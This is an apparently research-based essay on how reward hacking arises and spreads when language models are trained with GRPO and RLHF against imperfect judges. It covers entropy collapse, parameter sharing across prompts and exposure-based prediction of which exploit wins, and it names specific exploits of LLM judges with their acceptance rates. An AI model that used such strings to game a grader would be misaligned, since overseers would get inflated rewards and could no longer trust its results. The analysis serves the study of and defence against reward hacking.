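The band has a separate effect, called clipping, when training software updates the policy several times on one batch, as it often does. After the first update, the current policy differs from the one that generated the samples. With an upper bound of 1.2, a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once that probability has grown by a fifth. A token at 1% reaches the bound at 1.2%, while a token at 60% can rise to 72%, and a token above 83% can never reach the bound. The upper bound therefore mainly limits rare tokens. The lower bound stops a negative advantage from pushing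 a token below 80% of its earlier probability, which protects rare tokens from further losses.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) proves both effects for a simplified policy in which one token has nearly all the probability. Language models often satisfy this condition. In a run with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps. The effects disappear for an untrained network, whose token probabilities are nearly uniform.

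Park and colleagues also checked the effects with the optimiser that real runs use. They copied a model after one update and gave each copy the same second update with neither bound, only one, or both. The upper bound lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and the lower bound raised it by about 0.0006. With the usual symmetric band, the upper bound has the larger effect, so entropy falls. Park and colleagues found that training on random rewards reduced entropy in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Rare exploits can therefore become rarer even when the reward does not favour other behaviour.

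However, clipping is not the main cause of collapse. With one update per batch, the ratio is always 1, so the bounds never apply, yet entropy in the first row of the table still fell from 0.37 to 0.118.

The upper bound mostly slows the growth of a rare exploit that the judge accepts. If a one-token exploit can grow by 20% per batch, it takes about 47 batches to go from 0.01% of responses to 50%, compared with 35 at a bound of 1.28. This assumes that the policy samples the exploit in every batch. When Park and colleagues removed the upper bound in training on mathematics, the share of problems that the policy solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, while its average accuracy hardly changed (38.0% and 38.2%). Removing the bound seems to have helped less common correct solutions survive, and it would probably help less common exploits too.

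### How long an unsampled exploit has to wait

Training directly reinforces an exploit only when the policy samples it. Otherwise, the exploit's probability changes only as a side effect of updates to other responses. Suppose each training step draws 256 samples and the judge always accepts the exploit.

| Probability of the exploit | Average wait for the first sample | Chance of at least one sample in 250 steps | Chance in 2,400 steps |
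|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 4 steps | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,900 steps | 6% | 46% |

If the judge sometimes rejects an exploit, the exploit takes longer to earn a reward. In the run with the bracket, the judge accepted gibberish on 10.6% of problems, so a reward for gibberish would take about nine times as long as it would if the judge always accepted it.

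A modest loss of entropy can make a rare exploit all but disappear from the samples. Suppose a policy writes the exploit once in 1,000 responses and one ordinary response the rest of the time. If training sharpens the policy as much as halving the sampling temperature would, every probability is squared and then rescaled, and the exploit's probability falls to about 1 in 1,000,000. Real training does not sharpen all choices equally, but a rare opening token can still vanish from the samples.

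The waits in the table also assume that the probability stays constant. If it falls during training, the policy has most of its chances to learn a rare exploit early in the run. If an exploit starts at 1 in 1,000,000 and its probability halves every 50 steps, the policy will write it only about 0.02 times on average, however long the run continues, so there is about a 98% chance that it never appears. An exploit that starts at 1 in 1,000 and declines at the same rate would still appear about 19 times, mostly in the first 100 steps.

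### Groups that teach nothing

An exploit that appears in the samples may still not be reinforced, because GRPO gives every response in a group zero advantage when their rewards are equal. When exploits make up 98% of responses, a judge that only accepts or rejects will accept all eight responses in 85% of groups. If the rarer exploit B appears in a group at that stage, the judge accepts the other seven responses 87% of the time, and B's advantage is zero. If the judge rejects one of the seven, B has an advantage of 0.35, compared with the 2.47 it would have had as the only accepted response in a group early in training.

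A KL penalty in the training loss still acts on groups whose responses are all accepted or all rejected. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, drops this penalty and trains only on groups that contain both accepted and rejected responses (Wu, Huang et al., 2025, *Quantile Advantage Estimation*). This avoids updates on groups with no difference in reward, but it can't create a difference between two exploits that the judge accepts equally.

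Falling entropy and vanishing advantages often occur together because similar responses tend to receive similar rewards. Verma describes them as two measurements of the same failure, but either can occur without the other. For example, a policy that answers every problem with fresh random characters has very high entropy, but every advantage is zero if the judge accepts all the answers.

Reward models trained on human preferences behave differently because they rarely give responses equal scores. Suppose seven responses in a group repeat the established exploit and score 1.0, while the eighth uses a new one and scores 1.1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the new exploit an advantage of 2.47, and the advantage would be the same if it had scored 1.001. A continuous reward can therefore strongly reinforce a better exploit at any stage of the run if the policy samples it, so the main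 obstacle is the long wait for the first sample.

Groups can also become uninformative because every response fails. In one run by Yu and colleagues, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on a mathematics benchmark dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its responses had begun to run to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Most updates around that time contained no differences in reward, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from and never recovered.

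### Does RLHF cause mode collapse?

The best-known example of mode collapse in a language model comes from a model trained without reinforcement learning. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer janus, described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. Readers attributed this to RLHF, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the model by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples.

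OpenAI did use RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003, and it showed no such preference for 97. Across four prompts that asked for random numbers, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the two fine-tuned models. One proposed explanation is that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, so its entropy must also be similar. This holds when the penalty is strong, but a weak penalty limits the difference in entropy only very loosely.

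These tests show that a model can collapse without RLHF, and that RLHF does not always reduce next-token entropy on a particular prompt. They are poor evidence that RLHF preserves variety in general, because they cover only four prompts, all of which involve choosing one number. In longer texts, some users found text-davinci-003 more repetitive than its predecessor. For example, it kept returning to the same cheerful style of poem.

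Next-token entropy can miss lock-in, because a model can vary its wording and still use the same exploit. In a case that janus retells from Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, researchers there had over-optimised a language model against a reward for positive sentiment. Its text ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt, though the wording along the way could vary a great deal. This is an anecdote without published measurements, but it illustrates lock-in well.

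In a more systematic comparison, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues also found that RLHF substantially reduced output diversity compared with supervised fine-tuning on several measures, although the RLHF models coped better with unfamiliar inputs. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 shows that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well after RLHF. Overall, the evidence suggests that RLHF usually narrows a model's outputs, though supervised fine-tuning can do so too and the loss may not show up at the level of single tokens.

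### What an entropy curve can diagnose

A fall in token entropy is a useful warning that rare responses are disappearing from the samples. It doesn't reveal which responses they are, and many of them may be mistakes. Yu and colleagues separate the possibilities with an exact formula for the entropy of whole responses:

H = H(outcome) + P(accepted) × H(accepted responses) + P(rejected) × H(rejected responses)

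The first term is the uncertainty about whether the verifier will accept a response. In the example with A and B, this term accounts for 0.69 of the 0.94 nats at the halfway point, and the choice between the exploits accounts for the other 0.25. Much of the later fall in entropy occurs because the policy produces accepted responses more reliably.

Ordinary learning also lowers entropy. In 12 trained models, Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in rejected responses than in accepted ones, and the difference mostly persisted when they compared responses to the same problems. A policy that replaces wrong answers with right ones will therefore tend to lose entropy even if it keeps every correct method it had.

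Yu and colleagues also sorted valid solutions by mathematical strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies before and after training. One algorithm drove token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but the models trained with it kept 84% and 86% of their effective number of strategies. Each figure comes from a single run, and a language model judged which solutions were valid. Still, the results show that token entropy can fall almost to zero while most strategies remain.

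Entropy is also a poor guide to performance. It ranges from 0.015 to 0.884 in the table from Jin and colleagues, while accuracy stays between 42% and 45%. Its correlation with average accuracy during training was 0.42 on one mathematics competition, 0.05 on the following year's competition and −0.89 on a programming benchmark.

Averages can also hide exploitation that affects only some prompts. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) examined a small RLHF pipeline that included PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The study tracked each prompt from one checkpoint to the next and looked for cases where the learned reward and the scores from two external LLM judges moved in different directions. With aggressive PPO, 14.45% of these transitions between checkpoints counted as reward hacking (confidence interval 10.2% to 18.8%).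 A penalty for uncertainty in the reward model lowered the rate to about 11%, which is still within that interval. In 3 of 12 settings, the comparison by prompt revealed reward hacking that the checkpoint averages had missed. Averaging token entropy over all prompts could similarly hide a collapse on some of them.

Training can also fail when entropy is too high. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a study of agents, derives a condition under which this failure can begin. The condition applies to responses whose gradients point in similar directions, so that suppressing one also suppresses the others. If the gradients of the rejected responses are sufficiently larger than those of the accepted ones, an update lowers the probability of every response in the group, including the accepted ones. The lost probability moves to responses outside the group, and entropy rises if the likely responses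 lose the most.

Wu and colleagues observed such a rise, which they call entropy explosion, when they trained Qwen3-8B-Base using DAPO with a raised upper bound, a setting meant to prevent collapse. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80, mainly in responses with negative advantages, and stayed high and unstable after step 100 while accuracy levelled off. The model did not become more inventive, and its reasoning increasingly followed a few fixed templates. Early in training, the positions where it was most uncertain often held words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but by step 80 they mostly held "so" and "let". Entropy also rises in some over-optimised runs.

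## How shared parameters spread one exploit across prompts

A collapsed run usually ends with the same exploit on nearly every prompt. The policy that Zhao and colleagues trained answered 94% of new questions with "Thought Process:". The update law for a single prompt cannot explain this, because if every prompt had its own parameters, the policy would favour, on each prompt, whichever accepted response was most common for that prompt at the start. A run on 1,000 prompts could then end with hundreds of different exploits.

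In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each and rewarded answers that agreed with the model's other samples. Their theory for a single question predicts that the most likely letter at the start stays the most likely. But when they trained on all 64 questions, most ended up on the same letter, and some switched to a new letter after collapsing onto one. Hwang and Hwang attribute the switches to the parameters that the questions share.

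### Universal and prompt-specific exploits

Li and colleagues define the universality of an exploit, u, as the fraction of prompts on which the verifier accepts it. A universal exploit works on every prompt (u = 1), and a prompt-specific one works on a single prompt. Many exploits of LLM judges lie in between. In the run with the bracket, for example, the judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems.

Weak tests for computer programs create prompt-specific exploits, because a wrong program that passes the tests for one task is useless for another. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short programming tasks with about three tests each. Wrong programs made up a steady share of the rewarded responses throughout 400 steps of GRPO. The 55 programs in the largest category of wrong programs were all different. Policies trained with these tests ended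 only 0.2 percentage points behind policies trained with about 100 tests per task. No single exploit became dominant, though the models were small and the runs short.

### How an update for one prompt reaches the others

Let θ stand for all the weights of the policy. The gradient of log π(y | x) lists how fast the log-probability of response y to prompt x changes with each weight. The tangent kernel compares two such lists by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products:

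K((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ∇_θ log π(y | x) · ∇_θ log π(y′ | x′)

A small step that makes y′ more likely for prompt x′ also makes y more likely for prompt x if K is positive, and less likely if K is negative. K is zero when the two responses depend on different weights. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to success rates, calling interference between two prompts negative if an update that raises the success rate on one lowers it on the other.

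The kernel makes it possible to split the change in a response's probability into one contribution from each prompt. A prompt makes the response more likely if its rewarded responses have higher kernel values with that response than its rejected ones do. If the rejected responses have the higher values, the prompt makes it less likely. The total is the average over all N prompts:

d/dt log π(y | x) = (1/N) Σ_x′ Cov_y′[ r(x′, y′), K((x, y), (x′, y′)) ]

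Here r is the reward, and the covariance is over the responses y′ that the policy generates for prompt x′. Li and colleagues take this decomposition from earlier work. It is exact for very small gradient steps. The term with x′ = x is the effect of training on x itself. All the other terms are zero if every prompt has its own parameters.

### When other prompts reinforce an exploit

Suppose that the policy writes exploit h with the same probability p on every prompt, and that every prompt has the same pass rate V. Suppose also that h has a kernel value of κ with the same exploit on other prompts, and zero with all other responses. Each prompt on which the verifier accepts h then contributes κp(1 − V), and each prompt on which it rejects h contributes −κpV. The factors 1 − V and −V are simply the advantages of an accepted and a rejected response. Averaging over all prompts gives

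d/dt log π(h | x) ≈ κp(u − V)

This has the same form as the law for a single prompt. The exploit h acts as one action, and its reward u is the fraction of prompts on which it works. Training reinforces h if u is greater than V, that is, if writing h on every prompt would earn more than the policy earns now.

For example, suppose the verifier accepts h on 16 of 64 prompts, so u is 25%, and suppose p is 2% and κ is 1. When the pass rate is 10%, those 16 prompts contribute 0.288 in total and the other 48 contribute −0.096, so h becomes more likely. Once the pass rate reaches 50%, the totals are 0.16 and −0.48, so h becomes less likely, even on the prompts where the verifier accepts it.

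The threshold therefore rises with the policy's pass rate, whether the policy is giving correct answers or using another exploit. An exploit that works on 30% of prompts can grow early and then shrink, but u for a universal exploit stays above V until the policy passes on every prompt. By the same rule, in the run with the bracket, a policy that solves 40% of problems would learn to write "{" for the judge, whereas one that solves 80% would learn to avoid it.

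In a real policy, the probability of an exploit and its kernel values differ between prompts. Li and colleagues replace u with a weighted share:

u_eff = Σ_accepting κ_x′ π(h | x′) / Σ_all κ_x′ π(h | x′)

The sum in the numerator covers only the prompts on which the verifier accepts h, and κ_x′ is the kernel value between h on the prompt in question and h on prompt x′. To leading order, h is reinforced when u_eff > V. Prompts where the policy never writes h have no weight, so an exploit that works on few prompts can survive if the policy rarely tries it elsewhere. A model is unlikely to answer one task with a wrong solution to another, which may be why Zhang's wrong programs neither spread nor disappeared, but nobody has measured u_eff in those runs.

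The verifier's false-positive rate does not appear in the condition. A verifier that accepts more wrong answers on each prompt looks worse in an audit, but accepting more of them doesn't directly change whether training reinforces a particular wrong answer.

### A test with 64 multiplication problems

Li and colleagues tested the theory on the 64 products of two digits from 2 to 9. The policy was a transformer with only 101,706 parameters, and its answers were the 100 two-digit strings from "00" to "99", so the researchers could compute the probability of every answer exactly. On each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one of the 99 wrong answers. The researchers varied only how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

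The starting policy came from supervised training on a mixture of correct answers, random strings and 3% exploits. It was right 44.1% of the time. Its hack fraction (the probability that a rewarded answer is wrong, averaged over problems) was 0.128. The optimum under a KL penalty would leave this fraction unchanged, so any change comes from the path training takes toward that optimum.

Training ran for 400 steps with the Adam optimiser and ten seeds per condition. When each exploit worked on just one problem, the mean hack fraction fell to 0.025 and accuracy reached 97.4%. When one exploit worked on all 64 problems, the hack fraction ended at 0.160 and accuracy at 84.0%. Assigning problems to exploits at random, instead of grouping neighbouring problems, produced a similar pattern.

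The increase from 0.128 to 0.160 is weak evidence of amplification, because its standard error is 0.050 and one collapsed seed accounts for much of it. Li and colleagues had selected the smallest learning rate that came within 0.001 of the best verifier reward. Other settings gave much larger changes:

| Training method and learning rate | Change in hack fraction, exploit works on one problem | Change, exploit works on all 64 |
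|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam, 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam, 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam, 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO with sampled responses, 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| Plain gradient steps, 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |

The hack fraction ends higher for the universal exploit in every row. Whether it rises or falls during training depends on the learning rate, and with Adam at a rate of 0.01 even prompt-specific exploits grow. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for a ranking of exploits than for a fixed threshold between growth and decline.

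The simple condition u > V also gives the wrong numerical threshold. The pass rate started at 47.5%, but GRPO increased the hack fraction for exploits that worked on more than about 27% of problems, and plain gradient steps did so above about 7%. This is partly because supervised training had taught the policy each exploit mainly on the problems where it worked. When an exploit worked on a quarter of the problems, 68% of its total probability was on those problems.

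To remove this overlap, Li and colleagues trained starting policies that wrote the same wrong answer about equally often on every problem, and varied only which problems the verifier accepted it on. At the selected learning rates, training now suppressed every exploit that failed on some of the problems, including one that worked on half of them. With a learning rate of 0.003, the exploit that worked on every problem still grew strongly (+0.439).

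The theory assumes equal pass rates, although the researchers had deliberately made some problems much easier for the starting policy than others. It also assumes positive kernel values between copies of the same exploit, but 13% of the measured values were negative. Li and colleagues compared the weighted version's predictions with the exact effect of other problems on the odds between an exploit and the correct answer. The weighted version predicted the right direction in 70% of 672 checks on individual problems, and the simpler version with equal weights in 53%, hardly better than chance. The parts of the kernel that the theory leaves out had effects about as large as the part it describes.

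### Removing the shared parameters

The most convincing control gave each problem its own copy of the transformer. All copies started from the same checkpoint and trained for the same number of steps, each on only one problem. With a shared transformer, the change in hack fraction rose by 0.021 for each doubling of the number of problems where an exploit worked. With separate copies, it rose by 0.002, and the confidence interval included zero. A simpler policy, with a table of adjustable numbers for each problem, gave nearly the same result.

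An exploit can also be suppressed without sharing. In the separate copies, the hack fraction on the universal exploit fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 95.9%. The update law for single prompts can produce this fall on its own, because it favours the correct answer wherever that answer starts ahead. The odds of the exploit relative to the correct answer better isolate the effect of sharing. Compared with separate copies, a shared transformer lowered these odds by a factor of about 2.7 for prompt-specific exploits and raised them by a factor of about 8 for the universal one (geometric averages over problems).

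Gradients at the start of training were consistent with this. Gradients from different problems had an average cosine of 0.29 for an exploit that worked on every problem and 0.03 for correct answers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A training step that makes the exploit more likely on one problem therefore also makes it more likely on many others, while correct answers have to be learned more or less separately.

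### Two patches that look equally good

Li and colleagues also compared the effects of removing different exploits. They trained starting policies to produce a universal exploit, plus a prompt-specific exploit for each problem, and used a verifier that accepted both kinds. One patch made the verifier reject the universal exploit, and the other made it reject all the prompt-specific ones. Each patch removed 64 accepted combinations of problem and wrong answer, so counting verifier errors would not distinguish the two patches.

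At the selected learning rate of 0.001, accuracy reached 98.7% once the universal exploit was gone and 90.9% once the prompt-specific ones were. At a learning rate of 0.003, this accuracy gap grew to 38 points (confidence interval 22 to 55 points). The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in all these conditions, so it would not have revealed the gap.

The 38-point figure is the most favourable case. Policies with separate parameters also had a 6-point gap, because the starting policies did not write the two kinds of exploit equally often. Subtracting those 6 points leaves 32 points attributable to sharing at the higher learning rate, but only 2 at the lower one (confidence interval −3 to 7). Removing universal exploits first still seems sensible, since that patch did better at both learning rates.

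### Evidence from larger networks

The multiplication policy is tiny, and its exploits are planted two-digit strings. A language model can use the same exploit across prompts without repeating a string. For instance, a policy that writes new random characters for every problem probably uses mostly the same weights each time, so reinforcement on one problem could spread the exploit to others.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that when a language model was trained on batches of 64 to 128 prompts, almost all of the change in its output for a given prompt came from the other prompts' gradients, and less than 1% came from that prompt's own.

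Wilson and colleagues also introduced errors into the rewards for mathematics answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Reversing about 20% of the rewards at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged; its estimated cosine with the update from correct rewards was about 1. When they reversed the same share by a rule that rejected the longest correct answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones, the cosine fell to 0.29, and at 31% it was −0.13. Unrelated errors on different prompts mostly cancel out, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of prompts, while the sum of errors that share a direction grows in proportion to the number of prompts.

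The same comparison included a reward model trained on preferences, which is closer to RLHF, and its cosine was 0.982. Its errors shared a direction across prompts, but this hardly changed the update at the start of training. The measurement does not cover later stages, when the policy may write responses that the reward model overrates much more.

Training on more problems can also favour a shared exploit. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies majority-vote rewards, which reward agreement among the policy's own answers. This reward changes with the policy, so any answer becomes a universal exploit once the policy gives it to every problem. In Ding's model, with N problems, parameters that affect only one problem receive 1/N of the training signal, while a shared parameter receives all of it. With more problems, the policy takes longer to settle on a separate answer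 to each, which gives a shared preference more time to grow.

Ding tested this on a small transformer that compared two sums of digits. The ordinary network collapsed onto one answer more often as the number of training problems grew. A version built to cancel any shift common to all problems never collapsed, and adding an adjustable shared bias brought collapse back. The theory predicted individual outcomes less well. One network expected to be safe under the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

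A language model has shown the same kind of collapse. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, a 2026 study of training with imperfect rewards, Qwen2.5-3B learned from majority votes on science questions. After 846 training steps, it calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, then answered 0.

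Shared parameters do not always spread an exploit to very different prompts. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports that gradients from mathematics and question-answering prompts had a cosine similarity close to zero throughout joint training, although they could still interfere in particular parts of the network. *Co-rewarding* (2025) examined models that had collapsed during mathematics training. Models rewarded for their own certainty also produced repetitive output on programming and general-knowledge tests. Models rewarded by majority voting had almost the same scores on those tests as before the collapse, perhaps because they had only learned to put a fixed wrong answer in the final-answer box.

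## Which exploit wins first, and when another replaces it

A single judge can have several exploits that each work on most prompts. For example, the judge in the run with the bracket accepts "Thought process:" on 61% of problems, nearly as often as "{", so shared parameters could spread either one. Lyu and colleagues tested whether measurements taken before training can predict which exploit a policy will adopt first.

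### Exposure

Because training rewards only exploits that the policy writes and the judge accepts, Lyu and colleagues multiply two rates. The propensity of an exploit is the share of the starting policy's responses that use it. The false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it as a correct answer. If each training step draws N responses, then

exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate

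is the expected number of rewarded samples of the exploit per step at the start of the run.

In one run with 256 responses per step, 2.13% of the starting policy's responses claimed that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. The judge accepted this claim of authority on 61% of problems, so about 5.5 responses per step made the claim and about 3.3 of them earned a reward. A second exploit, which promised a proof from unnamed theorems, was accepted on 90% of problems. But the policy used it in only 0.59% of responses, so it earned a reward in only about 1.4 responses per step. The policy adopted the claim of authority first, although the judge accepted it at a lower rate.

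Both rates have to be measured on what the policy writes. In their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues measured propensity on 4,000 responses from each starting policy, and false-positive rates on 471 problems using the exact strings they expected the policy to use. A string's false-positive rate could differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for similar strings, so an audit that tests only broad types of exploit could easily be wrong about which exploit will win.

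### Fourteen exploits in one policy

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never used these exploits on its own. Of its 174,760 responses, 19 matched any of the 14 exploit families, so the combined exposure was below 0.03 even for a judge that accepts them all. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the exploits by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by exploits.

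The 14 families were split into three groups, and each exploit made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, depending on its group. These percentages rotated among the groups across three starting policies, so every exploit had each percentage once. Each exploit's propensity changed while its false-positive rate stayed the same, so the two could be separated.

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 GRPO steps, without a KL penalty. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, two sets of mathematics problems (hard and easy), and the three starting policies. Nine more used three other judges on hard problems to test whether the results carried over, and three were controls without planted exploits. Every 10 steps, the policy answered 100 held-out problems twice. Onset was the first of two consecutive tests in which one type of wrong but accepted response was at least 5 percentage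 points above its starting level.

Exploitation developed in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first exploit was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs, it had the highest product of the two without ranking first on either.

False-positive rates were much better at separating exploits that took hold in a run from those that did not. If one exploit of each kind is drawn at random from the 24 core runs, the one that took hold has the higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time and the higher exposure 97.4% of the time. An audit of the judge alone can rule out many exploits, because a policy cannot gain reward from a string that the judge always rejects. Predicting which of the rest will win requires knowing how often the policy writes them.

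The twelve correct predictions are less evidence than twelve independent runs would provide, because the runs began from only three starting policies, and runs from the same policy share its propensities. The direct test of dose was also inconclusive. Exploits took hold more often at higher doses (in none of 112 cases at 0.3%, 2 at 1.2% and 7 at 4.0%), but the p-value was 0.056. These cases involved only four exploit families, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.017.

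The product also helps to explain why policies in Huang and colleagues' experiments exploited a fine-tuned judge but not the model it was fine-tuned from, which also accepted many fake answers in tests. Huang and colleagues suggested that their policies were too weak to exploit the original model. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both judges, so the strength of the policy cannot explain the difference they found. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original model in only one of three. The original model accepted "{" on only 13% of problems and "Thought process:" on 37%, so the exposures were lower. The run that exploited it was the only one of its three in which the top exposure reached the level seen in other exploited runs.

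### Why rare exploits take longer

Before onset, each exploit that took hold had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded samples. If an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards, then doubling its exposure should halve the wait. Lyu and colleagues fitted this line to the 12 winners:

log(onset step) = 5.64 − 1.03 log(exposure)

It puts onset at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 68 for an exposure of 4. A slope of exactly −1 would mean onset time is inversely proportional to exposure.

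The gradient law for a shared exploit leads to nearly the same rule. While an exploit is rare, the policy's pass rate is roughly constant, and the exploit's probability p grows according to

dp/dt ≈ c p²

where c is larger the more often the judge accepts the exploit compared with an average response. With a starting probability of p₀, the solution is

1/p(t) = 1/p₀ − ct

so p shoots up as t approaches 1/(c p₀). An exploit that starts at half the probability takes twice as long. The number of samples collected on the way from p₀ to p₁ is proportional to log(p₁/p₀)/c, which changes much less with the starting probability. For example, an exploit that starts at 1% needs 2.5 times as many samples to reach 10% as one that starts at 4%. That is similar to the spread that Lyu and colleagues observed.

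In the main runs, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. Among the runs on hard problems with planted exploits, 12 of the 13 whose top exposure reached 1.92 were exploited, and none of the other 8 were. Exposures below 1.92 are not necessarily safe, because longer training would probably lower the threshold. The fitted line puts onset for an exposure of 1 at step 281, close to the end of these runs. The threshold also depends on the batch size. A batch of 8,192 responses contains 32 times as many exploits as a batch of 256, but each response has 1/32 of the weight in the average update, so an exploit's expected growth stays about the same.

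Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post by a company that offers reinforcement learning tools, also found that exploits that start out rare mostly spread slowly. Llama 3.2 1B wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using a particular word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.81% of stories at the start and in half of them by step 11. "Copper" took 45 steps to go from 0.31% of stories to half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100.

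As exposure fell, these waits grew much more slowly than one over exposure. "Copper" was 25 times as rare as "forgotten" but took only about 4 times as long. That is closer to what happens when a word's frequency grows at a constant percentage rate, so that the wait depends on the logarithm of its starting frequency. The comparison is imperfect because some words fit a forest story better than others, and because the waits ran until a word appeared in half of all stories. Still, the exact relation that Lyu and colleagues found may be specific to their set-up.

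### Two exploits that differ in opposite ways

Planting 14 exploits at once is artificial, so Lyu and colleagues also ran six experiments with only two each. Together, the exploits made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In each pair, one had the higher propensity and the other the higher false-positive rate. Before training began, they recorded which exploit they expected to win and a range for its onset.

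| Judge and seed | Winner (propensity, false-positive rate) | Other exploit (propensity, false-positive rate) | Exposures | Predicted onset | Winner's onset | Other's onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 0 | Claim of authority (2.13%, 61%) | Promised proof (0.59%, 90%) | 3.33 and 1.35 | 82 | 60 | None |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 1 | Claim of authority (2.16%, 61%) | Promised proof (0.39%, 90%) | 3.37 and 0.89 | 81 | 50 | 70 |
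| Qwen2.5-7B, 0 | "{" (2.46%, 69%) | "Thought process:" (0.66%, 86%) | 4.33 and 1.46 | 62 | 40 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 1 | "{" (2.58%, 69%) | "Thought process:" (0.56%, 86%) | 4.55 and 1.24 | 59 | 40 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 0 | Promised proof (1.40%, 90%) | Fake system message (1.87%, 30%) | 3.23 and 1.43 | 84 | 60 | None |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 1 | Promised proof (1.59%, 90%) | Fake system message (2.02%, 30%) | 3.66 and 1.55 | 74 | 50 | None |

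In all six runs, the exploit with the higher exposure won. Predicting the winner from the false-positive rate alone would have been wrong in the first four runs, and predicting it from propensity alone would have been wrong in the last two. With the same judge and false-positive rate, the promised proof lost when the policy rarely wrote it and won when the policy wrote it more often. This is the most convincing evidence that exposure predicts the winner, because each run also had its own starting policy.

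All six onsets fell inside the recorded ranges, but these were wide (44 to 153 in the first row), and every onset came earlier than the central prediction. The winners needed about as many rewards as in the main runs but collected them faster. Lyu and colleagues also avoided close contests by training a starting policy only if its top exposure was at least 1.3 times the next, and the actual ratios ranged from about 2.3 to 3.8. They dropped another pair because measurement uncertainty made its favourite unclear. Exposure may be a much less reliable predictor when two exploits have nearly equal exposure.

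### Why exploitation began on hard problems

All the exploited runs used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It had solved the easy problems five to seven times. Twelve pairs of runs shared a judge and a starting policy and differed only in the problems. In seven of these pairs, an exploit took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never occurred. Judges accepted 14.7% of exploits on both sets, so they were no easier to fool on hard problems.

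Lyu and colleagues explain the difference through GRPO's advantage. When a judge accepts a share q of a group of eight responses, each accepted response has an advantage of

√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

The vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems early in training, which gave an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted 61% to 67%, which gave an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. A reward for an exploit therefore counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

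This factor can't be the whole explanation, because some exploits had exposures as high as 9.4 on easy problems and still did not take hold in 300 steps. The line fitted to the hard problems predicts their onset at about step 28, and a 2.6-fold delay would move it only to about step 73.

The formula above leaves out rejected samples. Counting them brings back the threshold for shared exploits, because an exploit with false-positive rate f then has an expected advantage per sample of approximately

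(f − q) / √( q(1 − q) )

The claim of authority has a false-positive rate of 61%. Its expected advantage is about 0.98 when the judge accepts 21% of responses, but −0.06 on easy problems, where the judge accepts 64%. Training on easy problems would therefore slightly discourage this exploit, however often the policy wrote it.

An exploit with a false-positive rate of 90% would still have an expected advantage of 0.54 on the easy problems. But a policy that is already right most of the time can also raise its pass rate by answering correctly more often, which reduces the exploit's advantage.

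Expected advantage multiplied by propensity separated the exploits in the core runs slightly better than exposure did (99.3% against 97.4%), mainly because it ranked exploits on easy problems lower. This score is also the better guide when a judge accepts an exploit only slightly more often than ordinary responses. That happened in one of four runs that Lyu and colleagues repeated with an exploit blocked.

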